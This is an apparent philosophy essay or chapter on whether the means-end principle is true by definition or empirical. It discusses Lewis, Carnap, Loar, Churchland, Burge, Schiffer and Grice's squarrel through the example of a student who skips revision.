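David Lewis's version of the definitional view bears on this difficulty and also changes what is supposed to be true by definition. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces it with a detective explaining a murder in a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11.17, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, but by the end everyone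 understands them, because each stands for whoever did what the detective ascribes to him or her. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard turn out to be the only three people who fit the roles of X, Y and Z respectively, then X is Plum.

Suppose the detective made one small mistake, and Y really went up to the attic at 11.37. Strictly speaking, the story is true of nobody, but we would not conclude that Y didn't exist. The names refer to the three people who best fit the story, as long as they fit it well enough and no other three fit it equally well. Lewis calls such a trio a near-realisation.

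Lewis proposes that words like "belief", "desire" and "pain" work like the detective's names, with folk psychology as the story. The definition has four steps:

1. Collect the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour affect one another. A typical one might be that a person in certain mental states who receives a certain stimulus tends, with some probability, to go into certain further states and behave in certain ways. Include only what everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, since this is how we know the meanings of our words.
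2. Combine them into a theory which claims only that most of them are true.
3. Replace the mental terms with variables, as in Grice's two procedures.
4. Let each mental term name the state that takes its place in the one set of states that fits the result.

The second step is the important one here. Suppose that folk psychology contained only three platitudes:

- P: the means-end principle.
- Q: people do what they will to do when nothing stops them.
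- R: people who look at something in good light come to believe that it is there.

If "most" means at least two, the theory is "(P and Q) or (P and R) or (Q and R)". Suppose that one set of states fits Q and R but not P. The theory is still true, so people still believe and will things, although P, the means-end principle, is false. P is therefore not analytic, and neither are Q and R, for the same reason. The analytic claim is that either there are no such states as belief and will, or at least two of the three platitudes are true of them. Lewis makes the corresponding claim about the real list of platitudes, which is much longer. He thinks it explains why the platitudes have "a strong odor of analyticity" and why many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible.

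Ana has not willed the means tonight, but she may have been to every lecture, bought the textbook and lain awake worrying about the exam. If so, the state that led to all this does most of what folk psychology requires of willing. Lewis's platitudes are also about what people tend to do, so one evening may not make any of them false. On Lewis's version, we can therefore say that she wills to pass, believes that she has to revise, and does not will to revise. But then the means-end principle is no longer true by definition. Grice began from our feeling that Ana's refusal counts decisively against saying that she wills to pass, and on Lewis's version it is only one consideration among many.

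Lewis discusses making a different platitude compulsory, namely that nobody believes she is in pain unless she is. A set of states would then have to satisfy that platitude perfectly to count as mental states, however well it satisfied the others. Lewis neither endorses nor rejects this proposal, but he describes what would follow from it. If someone had the state that usually counts as believing oneself to be in pain, but lacked the state that usually counts as pain, he would have no mental states at all, rather than a mistaken belief, because his states would no longer fit folk psychology.

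Suppose the means-end principle is compulsory, and tonight Ana is in the states that usually count as willing to pass and as judging revision indispensable, but not in the one that counts as willing to revise. It follows that she wills nothing, judges nothing and isn't enjoying the film. It seems implausible that she could lose all these states just by going to the cinema.

To conclude, more mildly, that she only wishes to pass, we have to assume that she is in a different state tonight, wishing instead of willing. Perhaps people who refuse the means are always in this different state. But no definition could guarantee that, because it depends on what is going on inside them.

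### How one principle can be half contingent and half necessary

Lewis was developing an idea of Carnap's. Carnap had long wanted to say which sentences of a scientific theory are analytic. *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* quotes him recalling that he regarded this as a serious problem and saw no satisfactory solution. His eventual solution, first published in German in 1958, was to divide a theory into a Ramsey sentence and a conditional.

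Lewis writes the division in symbols in an earlier paper, *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). If T(t) is a theory that introduces the new terms t, its Ramsey sentence is ∃x T(x), "something fits the theory". The conditional, which Lewis calls the Carnap sentence, is ∃x T(x) → T(t).

The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence are together equivalent to the original theory. The Ramsey sentence entails everything the theory entails that can be stated without the new terms. The Carnap sentence entails only logical truths that can be stated without them, which is why Carnap counts only the Ramsey sentence as synthetic.

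If the theory is folk psychology, in a form that includes the means-end principle as a requirement, the Ramsey sentence is the claim that people have states which interact in certain ways. In particular, one of these states, together with another, leads people towards what they need to do to get what they are after. This claim might have been false. The Carnap sentence, which we can know to be true without observing anybody, is the claim that if people have such states, those states are judging and willing.

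The means-end principle follows from the two sentences together, but not from either alone. This explains both attitudes that Grice described. The principle seems contingent when we ask whether people might have been built differently, because we are then thinking about the Ramsey sentence. It seems necessary when we ask whether to call what Ana has "willing", because we then rely on the Carnap sentence. Neither attitude is a mistake, although Grice had suggested that we are torn because we fail to distinguish naming a state from defining one.

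With Ramsified naming, however, the conditional is contingent, because "willing" names the same state even in circumstances where a different state obeys the laws. On Lewis's account, the terms instead name whatever uniquely fits the theory in the circumstances we are considering. If human brains had worked differently and some other state had led people to pursue the means to their ends, that state would have been the state of willing. The conditional is therefore necessary, as this explanation requires.

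Lewis also disagrees with Carnap about what happens when nothing fits a theory's description. Chemists once supposed that burning things gave off a substance called "phlogiston". The Carnap sentence does not specify what the word names if there is no such substance, but Lewis thinks it obviously names nothing. If folk psychology turned out to be as wrong as the theory of phlogiston, nobody would ever have willed anything, however carefully we had defined "willing".

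Like Grice's explanation, the definitional view does not explain why we feel ambivalent about the means-end principle but not about the principle concerning after-images. Its defender has to add that some platitudes matter more than others. This is plausible, since a person who never saw after-images could still have plans, while someone who never willed any means would hardly have any plans. But it is an extra claim about the concept of willing that does not follow from the logic.

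### Smedslund and Bandura

Psychologists have had a similar argument about one of their theories. In 1977 Albert Bandura proposed that what people attempt, how hard they try and how long they persist depend largely on their self-efficacy, which is their confidence that they can carry out the behaviour, provided that they have the necessary skills and adequate incentives. He and his colleagues tested the theory on people terrified of snakes. Some handled a snake with a therapist's help, and others only watched somebody else do it. All of them then rated their confidence that they could perform a series of increasingly frightening tasks, and the experimenters compared the ratings with what they managed to do.

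The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund replied in 1978 with "Bandura's Theory of Self-Efficacy: A Set of Common Sense Theorems". He argued that the theory's main claims follow from the ordinary meanings of words like "want", "believe" and "try", so no experiment could refute them. One theorem is roughly that if a person wants to do something, is certain that she can, and nothing else intervenes, then she will try to do it. The proof is that if she doesn't try, then either she didn't want to, she wasn't certain that she could, or something intervened, and each of these contradicts an assumption. An experimenter who seemed to have found a counterexample would have to conclude that he had measured somebody's wants or confidence badly.

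Bandura replied the same year, in "On Distinguishing between Logical and Empirical Verification", that experiments can test his theory. He has a good case where the theory concerns the sources of people's confidence. Handling a snake with help might raise confidence more than watching someone else handle one, or less, and we cannot work out which from the meaning of "confidence". Smedslund's case is better on the step from confidence to trying, because Bandura's proviso about skills and incentives already excludes many of the cases in which a confident person would not try.

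Carnap's division suggests that experiments bear even on this step, though not by refuting individual theorems. Suppose a researcher asked a thousand students about their aims and beliefs and then recorded what they did. If twenty of them behaved like Ana, Smedslund could blame poor measurement. But if the students' behavior had no connection with what they told the researcher, or with anything else she could find out about them, she would have evidence that no states fit the theory, and so evidence against the Ramsey sentence. If that sentence were false, Smedslund's theorems would be true only in the sense that they applied to nobody.

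### Does the view withdraw the will too easily?

Suppose that Ana has turned down a holiday to be near the library and has set two alarms for tomorrow. She goes to the cinema at half past seven, walks out of the film at nine, and revises at home until three in the morning. If refusing the means shows that she doesn't will the end, then she stopped willing to pass her exam at half past seven and started again at nine. But she left the alarms on, and nothing except her trip to the cinema suggests that she ever stopped.

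Sayre-McCord's distinction between a person's standing desires and her occurrent wants, the ones that have prevailed over all their competitors, can make this sound more reasonable. Throughout the evening, Ana could have had a standing desire to pass the exam, even though for an hour and a half she most wanted to see the film. This is quite believable, but the principle then applies only to wants that have prevailed, and we have little evidence of which want has prevailed except what the person sets out to do. Narrowing the class of wants makes it easier to believe that the principle has no exceptions, but we then learn less from it about people who want to pass exams.

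We also can't tell from the definition whether to stop attributing the will or the belief to Ana. Observers who disagreed about that would have to look at more of her behaviour, such as her reaction to the friend in the foyer.

Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, object to relying on behaviour in this way. Lewis argues that anyone with beliefs must be at least minimally rational. Smithies and colleagues point out that this does not follow from the definition of belief without a further premise about what folk psychology contains. Lewis's premise is that folk psychology credits us with a modicum of rationality, though he denies that we have to be ideally rational. They reply that we can conceive of people who have beliefs and are as irrational as we like. They think Lewis goes wrong by defining belief entirely by its role in predicting and explaining behaviour, because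 we also know our own beliefs from the inside, as feelings of conviction.

If they are right, Ana may know that she believes revision is indispensable, whatever she does tonight. It is less clear that a similar argument would show that she still has the will to pass. The man who never trains may feel determined whenever he looks at a map of the Channel, but his friends will still doubt that he is set on swimming it. So the objection gives us some reason to stop attributing the will to Ana but keep attributing the belief to her, which was the definitional view's original recommendation.

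### Can a definitional truth explain an action?

Suppose Ana revises the night before her next exam, and we explain this by saying that she willed to pass and believed that she had to revise. If it is true by definition that anyone in those states wills to revise, we may seem to have explained nothing, like the doctor in Molière's play who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so.

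Sayre-McCord compares such explanations with ones about magnets. Before anyone had a theory of electromagnetism, people could explain why iron filings moved towards a rock by saying that the rock was a magnet. If the filings had stayed still, either the rock was not a magnet, the filings were not iron, or the conditions were abnormal. The connection is conceptual, because people identified magnets by their effects. But the rock did cause the filings to move, and anyone who had suspected a ghost learned something from the explanation.

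Sayre-McCord calls explanations like this promissory, because in giving them we assume that there is more to discover about what magnets are. What we discover may be disappointing, as it was with jade, which people identified by its colour and its hard, smooth texture until they found that it was two different minerals. Psychologists could likewise find that what we call willing is two quite different states. In that case "she willed to pass" would be a less satisfactory explanation than we had supposed, even if the means-end principle were true of both states.

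Lewis and Sayre-McCord agree that we don't need to add a law connecting will and belief with action to complete the explanation, but for different reasons. Sayre-McCord thinks that a law would be superfluous, because it would only repeat what wants and beliefs do. Lewis thinks that the explanation already implies the law. Nobody can will anything unless some state occupies the functional role of willing, and a state can do that only if it has the right lawful connections with other states and with behaviour. So when we say that Ana wills to pass, we are partly saying that such laws hold. Lewis shows that we can rewrite the explanation as the claim that there is exactly one set of states which obey the laws and which Ana is in.

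This seems the better account, because it shows what the explanation adds to the definition. It is contingent that people have states with these effects, and that Ana was in them that night. Something else, such as a bet with Ben, might have sent her to her desk. Kant, in contrast, thought that willing the end in a certain way and willing to act in that way were entirely the same. If he was right, Ana's will to pass cannot explain her will to revise, since nothing explains itself. The first can explain the second only if they are distinct states and it is a fact about Ana that the first leads to the second.

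## Loar's view: generalisations over functional states

In *Mind and Meaning*, Loar treats Ana's will to pass and her will to revise as distinct states, one of which can lead to the other. He identifies each state by its links to what she perceives, what she does and her other states.

### Propositions as labels for roles

Loar's laws include what people judge and will, which Grice left out of his. Ana's belief that the exam is tomorrow has different causes and effects from her belief that the library is shut, so the two beliefs need different functional roles. Nobody could list these roles one by one, because there is no end to the things a person might believe. Loar's theory instead has a limited number of laws containing variables for propositions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a proposition is what someone believes when she believes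 that something is so, and her belief is true if and only if things are that way.

In Loar's theory, propositions are indices of functional roles, roughly as numbers are indices of weight. When a melon weighs three kilos, the number three labels its weight but has no effect on the scales. The label is useful because addition matches what happens on the scales, where a three-kilo melon and a two-kilo melon together balance a five-kilo sack. Similarly, the proposition that the exam is tomorrow labels a state Ana is in but has no effect in her head. That label is useful because logical relations between propositions match causal relations between the states they label.

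A miniature version of the theory needs one law about input, one about how states affect each other, and one about output. Loar works with belief and desire, but willing suits Ana's case better:

- Input law: if p is true, and x is looking in good light at what makes it true, then x believes that p.
- Internal law: if x wills that E, and believes that E only if x does M, then x wills that x does M.
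- Output law: if x wills that x does M, and nothing stops x, then x does M.

The internal law is the means-end principle. To define belief and will without a circle, we replace "believes that p" with "is in b(p)", where b pairs each proposition with a state, and "wills that p" with "is in w(p)". The internal law becomes "if x is in w(E) and in b(E only if x does M), then x is in w(x does M)". The laws now describe a pattern of causes and effects, in which each proposition has one place on the side of belief and another on the side of will. Loar's explication of belief has this form:

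x believes that p if and only if x is in the state that has the role the theory assigns to p.

This is a Ramsified definition with the contents restored, and the states must again belong to a single system that obeys all the laws together.

A realistic theory would need many more laws. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, belief typically leads people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true, and people take their beliefs as given when they deliberate. None of these laws specifies what the states are made of. In *Must Beliefs be Sentences?*, Loar (1983) compares his theory with one based on the language of thought hypothesis, according to which the central causes of our behaviour include inner states structured like sentences. Philosophers who rely on that hypothesis explain what a person believes by what her inner sentences mean. Loar explains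 ascriptions of belief and desire first and anything linguistic afterwards. He claims that one advantage of this order is that beliefs could exist even if there were no sentences in the brain.

Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the language of thought, replied in *A Reply to Brian Loar's "Must Beliefs Be Sentences?"* (1982) that Loar makes too much of the contrast. Fodor thinks the only version of functionalism likely to work treats beliefs and desires as relations to mental representations. The internal law shows why this is attractive. Ana's will to pass has to combine with her belief about what passing requires, not her belief about what winning at chess requires, and her brain has to manage this even for aims she has never had before. If the belief and the aim share a part that stands for passing, a simple mechanism could match them. It is much harder to see how states with no parts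 could be matched. But Loar could accept all this as a discovery about how human brains fill the roles and still deny that it belongs in an account of what belief is.

### Ana in the miniature theory

Suppose Ana looks at the exam timetable at four o'clock. By the input law, she comes to believe that it lists her exam for tomorrow. She can't see that she will pass only if she revises tonight, so she infers it from past papers and what her lecturer told her, using internal laws that the miniature theory leaves out. If we take her at her word, by evening she is in w(Ana passes) and b(Ana passes only if she revises tonight). By the internal law, she then comes to be in w(Ana revises tonight), and by the output law, she sits down at her desk to revise.

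In fact she is at the cinema and nothing has stopped her from revising. By the output law, she does not will to revise. By the internal law, she therefore lacks either the will to pass or the belief that passing requires revision.

The miniature theory doesn't determine which of these she lacks, but it gives us a way to find out, because each state has many effects besides the one that failed to appear. If Ana wills to pass, and believes she will pass only if she is up by eight, she also wills to be up by eight. If she has set two alarms, and the state that led her to set them is still there when the film starts, that is evidence that she still wills to pass. Someone who knew which condition of her brain filled the role could check whether that condition was present, much as the engineer checks a thermostat by taking off the cover.

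If the check showed that Ana was in both states, the internal law as stated would be false of her. On a strict reading of the explication, she would then have no beliefs or aims, as happened with Lewis's compulsory platitude. Loar's theory is therefore plausible only if its laws describe how the states tend to affect each other, or if a person's states can satisfy the theory without fitting every law perfectly.

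### A phrase about conversation

One might sum up this theory by calling the principles of folk psychology "empirical generalisations over functional states". The phrase comes from a blog post in *Grice This* by Speranza (2012), who credits it to *Mind and Meaning*, without a page reference, and reports it as a claim about Grice's conversational maxims. These are the standards, such as being clear and not saying what you believe to be false, that Grice thought speakers rely on to convey more than their words mean.

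Someone can hold that speakers try to be clear, as an empirical generalisation, without having a view about whether willing an end involves willing the means. A person can mumble and digress without giving us reason to doubt that he has beliefs and wants. So even if the wording is Loar's, which remains unconfirmed, the post does not show that he applied it to the means-end principle. Speranza adds that Grice would have found the answer too dull even for the maxims, because Grice wanted to justify them as rational, not only to report that people follow them.

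The following therefore describes what Loar's theory implies about Grice's problem, not a reply he is known to have given. The phrase fits only part of what the theory implies.

### What is contingent and what the explication fixes

Suppose neuroscientists find three conditions of the human brain, N1, N2 and N3. N1 fills the role of willing to pass, N2 the role of believing that passing requires revision, and N3 the role of willing to revise. Several claims that sound alike now have different statuses:

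- People in N1 and N2 go into N3. This is contingent, since a drug might block the connection.
- Human beings have some system of states that obeys the laws. This is contingent too, since our ancestors might have evolved into creatures that ran entirely on reflexes.
- A state with the role that the theory assigns to p is the belief that p. The explication fixes this.
- Anyone who wills an end, and believes some action of theirs indispensable to it, wills that action. This follows from the explication, provided that the internal law is part of the theory and has no exceptions.

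The term "empirical generalisation" fits the claims about N1, N2 and N3 and about human beings, but not the means-end principle itself, stated in terms of will and belief. If a drug stopped N1 and N2 from producing N3 in everybody, and no other states filled these roles, N1 would no longer have the role of willing to pass. The drug would therefore not produce a population that willed its ends and neglected the means.

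Carnap divided scientific theories along similar lines, and Lewis applied the division to the mind. Loar differs from Lewis about where the fixed part comes from. Lewis took the meanings of mental words from what everyone knows about the mind. Loar held that "philosophical explication does not have to be seen as Moorean analysis" (quoted in Harris, *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*). Moorean analysis, named after G. E. Moore, spells out what a concept already contains. According to Harris, Loar's explications replace an ordinary concept with one suited to serious theoretical work, while changing the original as little as possible.

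Carnap, who popularised the term "explication", illustrated it with the word "fish". People once used "fish" for almost anything that lived in the water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded whales because they found it let them state many more general truths. Neither reflection on the old concept nor observation of whales had shown them that whales weren't fish in the old sense.

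If "willing" works like "fish", we don't need to find the means-end principle in the word's ordinary meaning. We can adopt a concept of willing that includes the principle because that concept helps us explain what people do. Loar's position is therefore easier to combine with Quine's doubts about analyticity, since it doesn't require a sharp distinction in ordinary usage between what words mean and what people believe. Grice had defended that distinction, so he had less need to avoid relying on it.

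### Does this answer Grice?

Loar's theory explains Grice's ambivalence much as Carnap's division does. The means-end principle seems contingent when we think of the states that happen to fill the roles, and necessary when we decide what to count as filling them.

The theory also helps explain why we feel ambivalent about the means-end principle but not about the after-image law, a puzzle that Grice and Lewis left open. If we delete the law that people who stare at a coloured surface and then a white one see an after-image, every belief and aim keeps its role, because no proposition got its place in the theory from that law. If we delete the means-end principle from the miniature theory, wills no longer interact with beliefs, and a state labelled "willing to pass" has no effects that suit the label. Ana can't pass directly, in the way she can raise her arm, so a will to pass affects her behaviour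 only through her beliefs about the means. We can test any law by asking whether the theory could still distinguish the states without it.

The test also gives sensible results in other cases. If people forget names faster than faces, that is a law about belief, but we could drop it and still identify what anyone believes. Some principle connecting ends with means must stay, but it need not be the exact one Grice stated. A theory that implied only that people usually will the indispensable means, or that they will some sufficient means, could also distinguish willing from believing. So the test supports treating the connection between ends and means as part of what willing is, but it doesn't show that the connection has no exceptions.

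Resolving the ambivalence is harder. Peter Strawson, who had defended analyticity with Grice, complained in 1963 that Carnap's method changes the subject. He wrote that someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart does not want a textbook of physiology. Loar may face the same objection. Grice was asking about our ordinary concept of willing, and if Loar replaces it with another, he may have told us only that the principle is necessary for the replacement.

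Loar can answer that his replacement is conservative. But it is conservative only if it agrees with most of our existing judgements about who wills what, and Ana is a case where those judgements conflict. Harris makes a related complaint about Stephen Schiffer, Loar's close colleague. In the 1980s Schiffer gave up conceptual analysis but kept the definitions of meaning he had reached by testing them against intuitions about cases. Harris asks whether Schiffer was entitled to keep them. If Loar includes the means-end principle only because it strikes us as part of what willing is, he relies on the attitude that Grice wanted explained. He has an independent reason to include the principle if it is needed to explain behaviour.

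### Churchland's law of action

In "The Logical Character of Action-Explanations" (1970), Paul Churchland argues that explaining actions does depend on a law. Suppose somebody says that Ben took the ferry because he wanted to catch his train. We could challenge the explanation by pointing out that Ben didn't know the ferry would get him there, that he thought the tunnel a better way, or that he wanted even more to stay at home with his daughter. We could also object that he had no idea how to get on a ferry, or that he was too ill to leave the house. Churchland thinks that these objections reveal what the explanation takes for granted. Putting the conditions together gives a law, which runs roughly as follows. A person will do A if she:

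- wants some end;
- believes that doing A is a way to bring it about in the circumstances;
- believes that there is no other way that she likes as much or more;
- has no other want that overrides this one;
- knows how to do A and is able to.

This law covers any means that a person thinks will work, whereas Grice's principle covers only indispensable ones, so the law needs a condition about alternatives. It also extends to action, and so does what the internal and output laws do together in the miniature theory.

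This could be a law of nature even if nobody would ever accept a counterexample to it. If Ana met every condition for revising but went to the cinema, we would say that some other want must have overridden her want to pass. Astronomers treated Newton's laws in much the same way. When Uranus did not move as the laws predicted, they supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another planet, which they called Vulcan, but never found one. Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's account of gravity.

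So people can protect a law from apparent counterexamples for a long time even though it is contingent and false. This weakens Grice's evidence that we treat the means-end principle as necessary. Our refusal to accept Ana as a counterexample might show only that the principle has worked well and that we have nothing better. But the astronomers who supposed there was another planet could point a telescope at where it should have been. Likewise, if we suppose that Ana had an overriding want, we need evidence of it besides her going to the cinema.

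Churchland's list doesn't establish that his law is true. People can know many ways in which an explanation may fail without knowing all of them, just as a driver can list a dozen reasons why a car might not start without knowing a law about when cars start. But the list does show that "she wanted to pass" explains Ana's revising only against a background of general expectations about how wants, beliefs and abilities work together. Loar needs those expectations for his theory.

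These generalisations could also turn out to be wrong. In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), Churchland argued that folk psychology is a theory with a poor record, which explains little about sleep, learning or mental illness and has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. He suggested that neuroscience might show there are no beliefs or desires. Loar's explication makes sense of this possibility, since people have beliefs only if they have states that fit the theory well enough. But our everyday success in predicting what other people will do is a reason to doubt it.

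### Leaving belief to science

Some functionalists would rather not rely on common sense at all, because they think psychologists will discover the role of belief and ordinary people may be wrong about much of it. Block called this view psychofunctionalism. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a version on which to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a structured mental representation. The generalisations that describe how people acquire, store and change their beliefs determine which relation it is.

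Their main opponent is Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that to believe something is to match, closely enough, a stereotype of how people who believe it are disposed to act and feel. In one of his cases, a person reads an email saying that a bridge will be closed, sets off along the usual route anyway, and remembers the email only when approaching the bridge. Schwitzgebel thinks there need not be a clear answer to whether this person believed that the bridge was closed. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think there is an answer, though we may not be able to work it out from the description of the case. They think the person had stored the belief but did not access it when choosing a route.

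If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right about what belief is, the driver is an everyday counterexample to the means-end principle as Grice states it. She wills to get to work and believes, in the sense of having stored the information, that the only way there is by another road, but she does not will to take that road. We could repair the principle by restricting it to beliefs that the person is using when she decides what to do. But our reason for the restriction would be a theory about memory, and we do not usually learn from such theories that a necessary truth needs correcting.

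Their theory also suggests experiments. Someone who knows that there are eight planets will agree that there are fewer than 127, though she has probably never thought about it. Other things being equal, inferring something takes longer than activating a stored representation. So if she has stored only that there are eight planets, she should judge that more quickly than she judges that there are fewer than 127. We can then use response times, rather than what we feel inclined to say, to judge whether she already believed that there are fewer than 127.

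Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also hold that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which may contradict one another. They cite Lewis, who believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway near it ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Different fragments can guide different activities, so one might supply what a person says while another guides much of what she does. Ana easily retrieves the belief that revision is indispensable when somebody asks her, but perhaps that belief isn't in the fragment that guides how she spends her evening.

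Under psychofunctionalism, the means-end principle could be necessary but known only from experience, like "water is H₂O", a possibility Grice didn't consider. It might have this status if psychologists found that the principle, suitably restricted, was one of the generalisations that make a state a belief or a will. If they found that quite different generalisations played this role, the principle would be contingent. In either case, our present reluctance to accept counterexamples would be little evidence of whether the principle is necessary.

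The disadvantage is that the view may exclude too many creatures. Block raised the case of Martians whose behaviour and everyday psychology are like ours but whose underlying mental processes are different. If the role of belief includes the way humans store memories, a Martian who makes plans, argues about politics and changes its mind in response to evidence will have no beliefs. Psychofunctionalists can avoid this by leaving the human details out of the role. But the more they leave out, the closer they come to the theory of everyday psychology that Loar started with.

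Perhaps psychologists won't find many laws to put in either theory. Harris points out that successful explanations in biology, neuroscience and psychology seldom derive laws from other laws. Scientists instead explain a capacity by finding the mechanisms that produce it. For example, they explain how a signal crosses a synapse by describing what the parts of the neurons do. Planning is one such capacity, which Harris describes as reasoning from our intentions and beliefs to further intentions. The means-end principle could then describe what planning does when it works properly, which would fit Grice's sense that the principle describes a mechanism. It would also make Ana less puzzling, since a person can have the capacity to plan even if it sometimes fails, just as a heart can miss a beat and still be a heart.

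### When the role is the same and the content is not

Loar's formula implies that two people whose states have the same role believe the same thing. Tyler Burge's 1979 example of a man with arthritis seems to be a counterexample. The man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, but he also thinks that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this can't be true, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burge then imagines that the man's body and its history are the same, but that the people around him use the word "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. The man would then not believe that he had arthritis in his thigh, since nobody, including him, would have the concept of arthritis. He would believe something else, which might well be true.

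If roles consist of what goes on between a man's senses and his muscles, they are the same in both situations, so the formula gives him the same belief in both. Burge, however, gives him different ones. Levine reports that Loar came to accept Burge's argument. Loar responded by distinguishing between the content a belief gets from the speaker's community and the content it has for the speaker himself, which depends on how he conceives of things and is often called narrow content. He thought that conceptual role could still account for narrow content. But he conceded that our words carry so much socially determined meaning that there may be no sentence that captures narrow content exactly.

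This is a considerable retreat, because Loar set out to explicate "x believes that p", and the role alone does not determine whether x believes that p when p is a proposition we would normally put after "that". Loar already planned to add a separate theory of what makes beliefs true, which allowed truth conditions to have a social basis. In *Beliefs and Concepts* (1982), Gilbert Harman objected to the division itself. He argued that we can't specify the roles of most concepts by looking only at the individual thinker, and that these concepts have no inner part that we could specify that way either. He thought that people who believe there is such a part confuse how a concept functions with how it misfunctions.

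For the means-end principle, however, narrow content is more useful. In both of Burge's situations the man wills to be rid of what he calls "arthritis", believes that he must see a doctor to get rid of it, and so wills to see a doctor, whatever his neighbours mean by the word. It matters, though, whether he thinks of his end in the same way when he wills it and when he considers the means. Someone who wants to see Cicero's house, and who believes that he can see Tully's house only by going to Rome, will not plan a trip to Rome if he doesn't know that Cicero was Tully.

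A similar point applies to the choice of propositions. Robert Stalnaker and others treat a proposition as the set of possible situations in which it is true. The proposition that Ben dials 391 is then the same as the proposition that he dials the product of 17 and 23, because there is no possible situation in which he does one and not the other. Suppose Ben wants to open a safe and knows that it will open only if he dials the product of 17 and 23. The internal law then implies that he wills to dial 391, and the output law implies that he dials it. But if Ben is bad at arithmetic, he won't dial 391 until he has worked out the product.

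Some philosophers have argued that functionalism requires propositions of this coarse kind. Defenders of such propositions may have to treat mathematical beliefs as beliefs about strings of symbols, since otherwise there would be only one mathematical truth to believe. In *Functionalism and propositions*, Fischer (1985) examines a class of functionalist accounts and finds none that is plausible, avoids circularity and makes the argument for coarse propositions valid. So Loar may be able to use finer labels, which distinguish dialling 391 from dialling the product. Fischer adds that he has not produced a functionalist theory that uses finer labels without circularity.

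### Schiffer's doubt

Schiffer once shared Loar's hope of explaining meaning in terms of psychology, and psychology ultimately in terms of physics. In *Remnants of Meaning* (1987) he argued that this explanation fails for belief. Believing that p is a functional state only if some theory assigns a suitable role to each proposition and is true of the people who believe that proposition. Schiffer doubted that common sense contains such a theory and saw no reason to expect scientists to find one.

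The miniature theory doesn't distinguish believing that neutrinos have mass from believing that gluons do. Suppose Ben believes that neutrinos have mass. He can't see neutrinos, so the input law doesn't apply. If we swap neutrinos and gluons in every proposition about them, and relabel Ben's states to match, b and w still satisfy the laws if they did before. This is because the internal law applies to ends and means of every sort, and the output law concerns what Ben does with his body.

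We could add laws that connect neutrinos with the sun or with radioactive decay. Physicists would satisfy them, but Ben, who read half an article, would not. The more laws we add to separate one belief from another, the fewer people will count as having either. Beliefs about visible things raise a similar problem. A sighted person who looks at a red flower comes to believe that it is red. A blind person can believe the same thing because a friend told her, though she has no state that responds to red flowers in that way.

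Loar was aware of the danger and wrote that his theory depends on roles that we can ascribe in common to different people. If there are none, he wrote, the language of thought theory has the advantage. Levine finds that Loar, in his later essays, mostly hoped that someone could separate the connections that make up a concept from those that people have simply learned. So Schiffer's objection is serious for the explication of "x believes that p".

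It does less damage to what the theory implies about means and ends, because swapping neutrinos and gluons changes what Ben believes but does not turn a belief into an aim. If we swapped b and w instead, the laws would fail, because looking at a closed bridge makes people believe that it is closed but doesn't usually make them will it to be closed. A theory might therefore explain what makes a state a belief or a will, even if it couldn't explain what makes it a belief about neutrinos.

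Defenders of the language of thought hold that an inner sentence is a belief or an aim because of its functional role, but that its meaning depends on something else, such as its causal connections with the world. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum trace the usual metaphor of beliefs and desires kept in separate boxes to a 1981 paper by Schiffer. If this division between role and meaning is right, the role of willing can include a tendency to adopt the means to any end, without our first having to find a separate role for every proposition.

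## The view that the principles are standards by which we deem agents rational

Loar can keep the means-end principle in his theory because without it we could not tell willing from believing. Grice instead chose the laws by asking which of them a sensible designer would build into a creature that had to keep itself alive. That question concerns how a creature ought to work, and it leads to a third view of the principle. On this view, the principle describes an ideal, and we ascribe beliefs and aims to people because they come close enough to it.

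### Toby and the nuts

Grice's simplest creature is the squarrel, which is something like a squirrel. A squarrel called Toby has some nuts in front of him and gobbles them. Squarrels often do this, especially when they have not eaten for a while, and Grice wants to explain it psychologically. He uses three states, which he calls willing, prehending and joining. Prehending is a primitive kind of perceiving, and joining is a primitive kind of judging. He introduces each state by a law about what causes it, which holds other things being equal:

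- Willing: a squarrel that goes without food for long enough can no longer do what squarrels do, including eat. Going without food for a shorter time puts it in a state that eating brings to an end. Grice calls this state willing squarrel-food.
- Prehending: if a squarrel is familiar with nuts, having nuts in front of it puts it in a state that Grice calls prehending nuts as in front.
- Joining: if a squarrel has often gobbled nuts in front of it when it willed food, and this put an end to its willing, it comes to join food with gobbling nuts in front.

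One more law concerns behaviour. If a creature wills something, prehends things of some kind in some position, and joins what it wills with doing a certain thing to things of that kind in that position, then it does that thing. Toby has not eaten since yesterday, so he wills food. He prehends the nuts as in front of him, and he has learned to join food with gobbling nuts in front of him, so he gobbles them.

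Grice avoids the behaviourist's circle here by tying willing to hunger, and prehending to the nuts, before he says anything about what Toby does. But Toby does not yet follow the means-end principle. He does not judge that gobbling is indispensable, and he goes from willing food to eating it without first willing to eat. Grice is only illustrating a method, and he leaves out what a more realistic theory would need, such as something that could frustrate Toby's motives.

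### The designer

Grice asks us to imagine a "genitor" who designs living things and cares only about their survival. The genitor hands his designs to an engineer, who has to make them work by physics and chemistry. The genitor gives a creature psychological states only if it needs them for behaviour that helps it survive. A plant that absorbs whatever reaches it needs none, but an animal whose food is scattered must find it, so it needs states something like Toby's. Grice proposes that a law helps to define psychological concepts only if the genitor would have reason to install it.

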